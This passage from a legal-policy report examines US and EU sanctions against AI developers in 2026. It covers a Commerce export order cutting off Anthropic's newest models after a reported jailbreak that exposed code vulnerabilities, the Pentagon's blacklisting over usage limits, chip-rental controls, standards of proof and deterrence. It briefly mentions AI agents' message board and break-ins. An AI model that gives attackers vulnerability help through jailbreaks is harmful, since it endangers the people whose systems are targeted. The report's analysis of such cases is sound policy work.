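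The board's standards could matter more than the money, because a developer could not rewrite them to suit itself the way it can rewrite its own framework. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the bill by early October, and a House draft would instead block state laws on AI development for three years.

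## Export-control orders and blacklists

Under export law, the US Commerce Department can stop a company from supplying an AI model if officials identify a risk to national security. It does not have to prove a violation or go to court first. It can require an export licence, which works as a ban if the department refuses the licence or takes months to decide. The requirement can apply to one exporter, one buyer or a whole country. Ignoring it is a crime, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

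Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), normally sets export licence requirements in public rules. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. In June 2026, it used one for the first time to cut off access to an AI model.

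### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents.

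Americans also lost access, although the order did not apply to them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A billing address does not reveal citizenship, and giving even one customer access by mistake could have violated the order.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

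Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, saying that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic found other public models could discover without a jailbreak. The company added that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

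These accounts are partly compatible, because a request that helps a defender repair a program can also show an attacker where to break in. The important question is whether Fable gave attackers more help than models already on sale. Four members of Congress from both parties raised this in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, asking whether Commerce had tested competing models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). An official evaluation would carry more weight than a tip from another company. But according to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, so the company could not answer it point by point.

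Lutnick cited two legal provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for applying section 744.22(b) to every foreign person. The risk of Russian military intelligence getting the models does not obviously justify denying them to a hospital in Norway, though Commerce could reply that a Russian agent can easily pose as a Norwegian customer.

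The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

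According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models. These promises resemble the commitments that can end an EU case, but they are so broad that the government and the company could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had kept them.

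### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The Commerce Department can require an export licence only for an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, the government treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a customer in Toronto sends a prompt to a server in Virginia and reads the reply, it is unclear whether anything has legally left the United States. Commerce could identify the export in three ways.

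| What counts as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can access them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Individual answers | Foreign users who get dangerous information | Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

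The government's best argument is that some of the model's answers count as technology under the regulations, which define it as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that answers that help someone build tools for cyberattacks, for example, could meet this definition. Such answers are clearly released, because the user receives them. To justify a ban on all foreign use, however, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them, so the legal argument depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

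Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that Commerce will also base an argument on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If this transfers much of the original model's ability, giving access to the model starts to look like handing over the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way.

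The journal responds that the mere possibility of distillation should not turn every chat into an export. It compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the object code that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

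Commerce's past advice is the biggest obstacle. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it lacked that power. Courts give limited weight to bills that have not become law, but the opinions are harder to dismiss because cloud companies had relied on them for years.

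The order was strongest where it covered foreign employees who worked with the weights, and weakest for ordinary customers, who see only answers.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026) and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Legion dropped the case in early July because the order had been lifted (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). An order that lasts less than three weeks can do great damage and end before a court reviews it. Because no judge ruled on the export question, Commerce could make the same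 claim against another developer.

### The voluntary testing framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models that called for a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. Under the order's terms, nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

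The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only", citing OpenAI's decision on 26 June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the government picking the customers". When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

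No law makes a developer wait for approval, so this is not licensing in the strict sense, but a company that releases a model against the government's wishes risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. Losing its best model for even 18 days could easily cost a large developer more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The threat is weaker if remote use does not count as an export, but a developer that sued to prove this would have to keep its model offline during the case unless a judge suspended the order.

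The secrecy also makes the system unpredictable. A developer cannot design its tests around a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could give its political allies early access to powerful models. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly repeated, on the day it switched off Fable, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

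### The Entity List

Unlike is-informed letters, which bind exporters, the Entity List names foreign buyers. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on it. A majority can add an organisation if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it acts against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee does not have to hear from the organisation first.

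A listed organisation keeps its property and can still sell its products in the United States, but its suppliers need a licence to send it the items covered by its listing. BIS often reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. For an AI developer, the most important of these items are chips. The controls also cover some goods made outside the United States. In October 2023, BIS listed 13 organisations for their work on chips and AI and restricted chip factories anywhere in the world from supplying them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024, it added 140 more, mostly Chinese. It also extended the controls for 16 listed organisations to certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment produced with US technology, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

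Getting off the list is harder than getting onto it. An organisation can ask in writing to be removed and explain why the listing is wrong or out of date, but the committee must agree unanimously, and there is no administrative appeal.

The US Commerce Department added the Chinese AI developers SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek to its Entity List in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, saying its research helped to modernise China's military. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. Commerce did not base any of these listings on a failure to test or secure a model, so a developer would learn little about safety from them. A listing also does not necessarily stop a developer's work. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and continued to release models.

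As of July 2026, BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cited.

### Chips rented abroad

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them from a data centre in another country. BIS restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including China,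 Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The unit is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A limit of 12 million therefore allows roughly 760 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed for ordinary 16-bit training, those chips would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough computing power below the limit to adapt existing models, but not to train a new frontier model at a competitive speed.

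Spreading one large training run over several data centres would do little to keep the developer below the limit, because the rule counts "linked" centres together if they share work as a single system. Separate, smaller jobs at unconnected sites could still stay below it.

Much of the burden falls on suppliers, who must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know about the prohibited use if the centre cannot or will not provide enough information. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a licence may be necessary if a company from an unrestricted country uses the centre to train a model for a Chinese company.

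The licence requirement also covers chips already in place. If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to a restricted company, the change of use counts as a new transfer and needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get one.

The rule also generally requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between approved organisations. Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations. Import restrictions would be meant to pressure a government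 that had not enforced the rule, but they could hurt local companies that had followed it.

BIS has a better legal argument here than it had in June, because chips are physical goods that it already controls. But BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, and it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without that act.

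The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Commerce had never enforced. The repeal removed the specific control on exporting the weights of advanced models. Five months after blocking Fable and Mythos, Commerce had a detailed public rule for chips but no comparable rule for models, so it would probably have to send another letter in a similar case.

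### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the Pentagon when it received the export order from another part of the government. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in early 2026 for insisting on limits to the use of its models. That blacklisting was almost the opposite of a sanction for poor safety.

Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 27 February 2026 to drop them. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without restrictions.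 These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second implied that its models were essential to national security.

On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. He issued the formal designations in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

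Anthropic won in California. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in military systems, but the government later conceded that the company had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she permanently barred the measures.

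On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation of the company, which it had issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The law, which does not mention an adversary, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design, and that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa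 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two restrictions in dispute were contract terms. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The majority had a point that the Pentagon needs to know its software will work in an emergency, but it relied on limits that Anthropic trains into Claude and on past refusals that the company had since resolved. All leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could apply to any of them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials warned in October that the ruling could discourage safeguards.

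In practice, the ban is narrower than the one Hegseth announced. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. But contractors may use it elsewhere, and the appeals court's ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

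## How much proof each kind of sanction needs

The two courts that ruled on Anthropic's designation disagreed mainly because they applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk. The result of a sanctions case also depends on which side must prove the facts (the burden of proof) and how convincing the evidence must be (the standard of proof). Both vary so much that the same test result could justify taking a model off the market for a month but be too weak to support a fine.

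The thresholds below are listed from lowest to highest, but the order is approximate because they come from different legal systems and courts have applied few of them to AI.

### Thresholds for preventive measures

The European Commission needs only "a prima facie finding of an infringement" to order an interim measure, if the case is urgent. EU competition law uses almost the same test. In *La Cinq v Commission* (1992), a French television channel wanted urgent access to shared sports broadcasts, and the Commission refused to act because it saw no clear and flagrant violation. The court annulled the refusal because a prima facie finding doesn't need the certainty of a final decision.

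Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements*, adding an organisation to the Entity List requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens US national security or foreign policy. The US Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to describe what a police officer needs before briefly stopping someone in the street. BIS can even list an organisation for something outside its control, for example if its government keeps preventing US officials from checking how it uses American goods. But BIS cannot list US persons, which include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

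An is-informed letter may be even easier to justify. The rules allow one when there is an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use or user, and they don't specify how strong the evidence of that risk must be.

### What an exporter must have known

Many export rules apply only if the exporter had "knowledge" of a forbidden use or buyer. This threshold differs in kind from the others because BIS has to prove a state of mind. The definition, quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew or, according to a 2004 BIS notice, wilfully avoided facts.

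A company therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions. BIS advises exporters to look for "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that a product may go to the wrong place or user. Under November's chip rule, it is a red flag if a data centre does not disclose information about its customers, according to National Law Review (2026).

Companies have begun to pay penalties under the wider meaning of knowledge. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to a $140 million resolution over exports to China, pleading guilty to a crime and settling separately with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) says the settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know" and describes this as an escalation from cases based on actual knowledge.

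### Civil penalties and crimes in the United States

In most US civil cases, the side with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence", or "balance of probabilities"). California's Evidence Code makes this the default, and SB 53 does not set a different standard. The attorney general would therefore have to show that a developer probably broke its safety framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention intent or negligence, so an honest mistake can still be a violation. A developer that argued a false statement was reasonable and made in good faith would probably have to prove that.

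Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suggests that judges explain this to juries as proof that leaves them "firmly convinced" of guilt. To convict a developer of ignoring an export order, prosecutors would also have to prove that it acted wilfully, which broadly means that it knew its conduct was unlawful. An accidental release to one foreign customer would not normally meet that test but could still lead to a civil penalty.

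### What the Commission must prove for a fine

A fine under the AI Act probably needs stronger evidence than a US civil penalty. The European Commission bears the burden of proof in competition cases, where it also fines companies a share of their turnover. In *JFE Engineering v Commission* (2004), about a steel tube cartel, the court required "sufficiently precise and consistent evidence" to support a "firm conviction" that the infringement took place. If the judges are still in doubt, the company wins. No single document has to prove every part of the case, as long as the evidence as a whole does.

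The EU courts are especially demanding about circumstantial evidence. In *Ahlström v Commission* (1993), the Commission had inferred collusion from wood pulp producers' similar prices. The Court of Justice ruled that parallel prices prove collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation. Experts appointed by the Court found that the structure of the market could explain the prices, and the Court rejected most of the Commission's case.

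No court has yet applied these judgments to the AI Act. Competition law expressly puts the burden of proof on the Commission. Article 101 of the Act does not, but it allows a fine only when the Commission "finds" an infringement, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the presumption of innocence. Judges are therefore unlikely to let the Commission fine an AI provider on weaker evidence than it needs to fine a company under competition law.

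Under Article 101, the Commission must also show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", including when the violation is a failure to answer questions or provide access to a model. Two judgments from other fields suggest how courts might interpret this requirement. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that freight companies could not escape a competition fine on the grounds that their lawyers had told them their conduct was legal. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, it held that a regulator can fine a company without showing that its management knew about the violation, provided the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement.

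On that approach, OpenAI could not defend itself just by saying that the leaders of its July response did not know about the agents' message board, since another team did. Anthropic's case is less clear because it began with the misunderstanding with Irregular. The Commission would have to show that a careful provider would have checked the connection. A careful provider probably would have, but the break-ins alone do not prove it.

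### What judges check afterwards

Courts can review a measure strictly even when the threshold for imposing it is low. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), usually called Kadi II, the EU's top court explained how judges should examine a sanctions listing. Yassin Kadi was a Saudi businessman whom the UN had listed in 2001 as a suspected financier of terrorism. The EU froze his assets and decided in 2008 to keep them frozen, although the Commission had seen only a summary of the reasons for his listing and none of the evidence.

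The Court said that authorities may list someone on suspicion, but the decision needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". If the person sues, the authority must prove that its reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to disprove them. One good reason is enough to uphold the listing, but the judges must check that the facts behind it are true.

The Court rejected all five reasons for keeping Kadi on the sanctions list. One was too vague because it did not identify the companies or dates involved. The other four were specific enough, but three had no evidence to support them. The fourth concerned a man Kadi had hired in 1992, which might have justified listing Kadi in 2002 but was too old to justify keeping him listed in 2008. If the EU ever listed an AI developer, for example over cyberattacks, the age of the evidence could matter a great deal, because a test of one model is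 weak evidence about a model two generations later.

US judges usually ask a narrower question under the Administrative Procedure Act. They set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", including one whose conclusion has no rational connection to the facts. Factual findings need "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept them. A judge who would have decided differently must still uphold a decision that meets these tests, and judges defer even more when national security is involved.

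### How Xiaomi overturned its listing

Xiaomi, the Chinese smartphone maker, won under this deferential test. On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon listed it as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The Pentagon gave no reasons at the time. After Xiaomi sued, the government produced a two-page memorandum that cited two facts: Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and AI, and its chief executive, Lei Jun, had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

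In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing on 12 March, three days before the restrictions were due to begin. He found that the memorandum misquoted the law and didn't explain how the two facts supported its conclusion. He also found that the Pentagon had defined "affiliated" too broadly by saying it could cover a company that merely shared a "common purpose" with the Chinese military. Contreras held that the word meant common ownership or effective control, which is close to the definition in the Pentagon's own regulations.

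The third fault was that the evidence was weak. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award as Lei, including the makers of infant formula and a well-known chilli sauce. Nearly every phone maker was investing in 5G and AI, and Contreras worried that the Pentagon's reasoning would let it list any Chinese company whose technology had a military use.

Xiaomi also had to show that it could not wait for a final judgment. Its market value had fallen by about $10 billion, and the company could not recover the loss from the government, which is immune from such claims. In May the court cancelled the listing with the government's agreement. That month Contreras also blocked the listing of a mapping company in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021).

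These victories depended on unusually poor evidence. In 2025 another judge in the same court upheld the Pentagon's listings of the laser-sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI under a newer law with a broader definition.

A company that Commerce puts on the Entity List would also struggle to win the way Xiaomi did, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions Commerce makes under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. When Changji Esquel, a Chinese clothing maker, challenged its listing over alleged forced labour, the D.C. Circuit let it argue only that Commerce had plainly exceeded its legal powers, and ruled against it in 2022. The same exemption would have made it hard to attack the June 2026 order against Anthropic as arbitrary, however thin the evidence. Legion LegalTech's argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the act was therefore more promising.

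### Evidence the company cannot see

Export orders and blacklists often rest on secret intelligence, and a company can hardly rebut evidence it has not seen. Under Kadi II, the judges can see all the evidence. If they see no good reason for secrecy and the authority still refuses to disclose some of it to the company, they ignore that part. If the secrecy is justified, they can order a summary and must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the company could not challenge it.

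A provider's outside lawyers can normally read the full file in an AI Act fine case. In exceptional cases, the European Commission may withhold a document even from them if disclosure would hurt the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence. A victim's full network logs might qualify. But the more of a document the Commission blacks out, the harder it will be for the Commission to use it as proof.

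US courts also let the government withhold classified evidence but expect it to share the rest. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before losing the wind farms it had bought near a Navy site. Under the supply-chain law used against Anthropic, the government can show classified material to the judges without showing it to the company.

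Courts disagree about when the government must hear a developer it sanctions. Judge Lin, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, because it had shown no urgency. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice and a later chance to reply.

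### Nine successes in 500, under each threshold

The earlier example of nine successes in 500 tries, against a limit of 1%, shows how far apart these thresholds are. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would have about a 7% chance of nine or more successes. The table assumes that each set of rules contained such a limit.

| Threshold | Would the result meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU interim measure | Probably | The rate is nearly twice the limit, though the Commission must also show a risk of serious damage |
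| Entity List | Perhaps, for a foreign developer | The result is a specific fact, but officials must connect it to national security |
| "Knowledge" in export rules | Not by itself | The result doesn't reveal what the developer knew |
| US civil penalty | It depends on how common violations are | The state must show that a violation is more likely than not |
| EU fine | No | Chance is still a plausible explanation, and negligence needs separate proof |
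| Criminal conviction | No | The doubt is too large, and the result says nothing about wilfulness |

For a civil case, suppose again that compliant models have a true success rate of 1% and violators 2%. Then 3.6% of compliant models and 12.6% of violators would succeed exactly nine times in 500 tries, so that result is 3.5 times as likely for a violator. If a tenth of 1,000 tested models were violators, about 32 compliant models and 13 violators would get exactly nine, and the chance that a model with this result was in violation would be 28%. If half were violators, the chance would be 78%. The state's evidence would pass the civil threshold of 50% only if more than about 22% of comparable models broke the rule.

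These figures are lower than the 53% and 91% given earlier for models with nine *or more* successes, because that group includes models that did much worse. A judge who knows the exact score should use it instead of the range.

With 36 successes in 2,000 tries, the result would be about 150 times as likely for a violator as for a developer that complied, and the chance of a violation would be 94% even if only a tenth of models broke the rule. That is more than enough proof for a civil penalty. It might also produce the firm conviction needed for an EU fine, if the Commission could prove negligence. A provider would have a good defence to the negligence claim if it had run its own 2,000 requests before release and seen 12 successes, but not if it had run none.

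Judges may also be reluctant to rely on the general odds. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts driver said a bus had forced her off the road, and the defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The court held that favourable odds were not enough without evidence about the actual bus. An attorney general would therefore have a stronger case with evidence specific to the model, such as an engineer's message that a filter was failing.

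### Whether greater danger justifies weaker proof

The case for a low threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* is the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market, and *C* is the loss from restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is better if *p* × *H* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* must exceed *C* / (*C* + *H*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91%.

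If a wrongful suspension cost $100 million and a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold would be about 9%. The 28% chance in the example would easily justify a suspension, although it would not be enough to win in a civil court.

Courts have upheld preventive rules without conclusive proof of harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in petrol and accepted that a lower risk can justify action when the potential harm is greater. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite scientific uncertainty, but added that a precaution cannot rest on "mere conjecture". Article 93 of the AI Act fits this approach because it does not require a violation.

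The main difficulty is estimating *H*. A model that exceeds a 1% limit on harmful answers won't necessarily cause a disaster. If each violating model had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $1 million, and the threshold would rise from 9% to 99%. An official can justify a sanction on almost any suspicion by assuming a large enough catastrophe. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, so the formula can't set the threshold by itself.

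Low thresholds also make abuse easier, because an official with a bad motive needs little evidence to justify a sanction. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used Xiaomi's victory to argue that courts must check such national security claims. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises the same worry about a domestic company. Just after the government branded the company a security risk, the Pentagon was still negotiating with it and wrote that "we are very close here", which Lin treated as part of the evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit's majority reviewed the other designation and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern and no retaliation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that this support included the theoretical possibility that Anthropic could push updates to the software. If judges accept a theoretical possibility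 as evidence, they will struggle to distinguish a real concern from a pretext.

The argument from catastrophe is strongest for short emergency orders, because waiting for better evidence could be disastrous and officials can lift the order if they were wrong. It gives much less support to a fine, which can wait until the investigation is over. It weakens the longer an order lasts, since the authority has had time to run a bigger test. A sensible law would therefore let officials suspend a model briefly on limited evidence and require stronger evidence for each extension. The EU's rules on interim measures do not raise the standard of evidence in this way.

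## Whether penalties are large enough to deter

A strict standard of proof protects innocent developers, but it also lowers the chance that a guilty one will be penalized. In the standard economic model of deterrence, published by the economist Gary Becker in 1968, that chance matters as much as the size of the penalty. The model assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more by it than by spending their time and money on something else (Becker, 1974, *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 essay).

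### The deterrence formula

Becker writes the offender's expected utility as *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*). *Y* is the gain from the offence, *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* is the punishment converted into money, and *U* is the value the offender puts on a given sum. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to *Y* − *p* × *f*. The penalty deters such a company if *p* × *f* is greater than *Y*.

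To deter an AI developer, the full cost of a sanction must exceed the extra profit from breaking the rule divided by the chance that an authority detects, proves and punishes the violation. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $500 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model early. If the chance of a sanction is 30%, the penalty must exceed $500 million / 0.3, or about $1.67 billion. If the chance is 10%, it must exceed $5 billion.

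Taking back the profit is not enough to deter a violation. If the authority recovered only the $500 million, the developer would keep it in the other 70% of cases and come out $350 million ahead on average. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) makes a similar argument about models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and calls for remedies that apply to the model itself, as the FTC's order against Everalbum did. In the example, losing the model would deter the developer only if the model was worth more than $1.67 billion to it.

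The formula also applies to carelessness. Suppose checking network connections costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%. If a break-in carries a 30% chance of a $1.5 billion penalty, the check reduces the developer's expected penalties by $18 million. If the penalty is only $1 million, the reduction is $12,000, and a company that considered only penalties would skip the check.

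### Current and proposed penalties

Anthropic can serve as a test case because it published its accounts before its stock market listing. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for 2026 would be $50.2 billion. The table applies these figures to the imaginary early release.

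| Sanction | Calculation | Size | Average cost at a 30% chance | Chance needed to outweigh $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One civil penalty under SB 53 | Legal maximum | $1 million | $300,000 | Too small even if certain |
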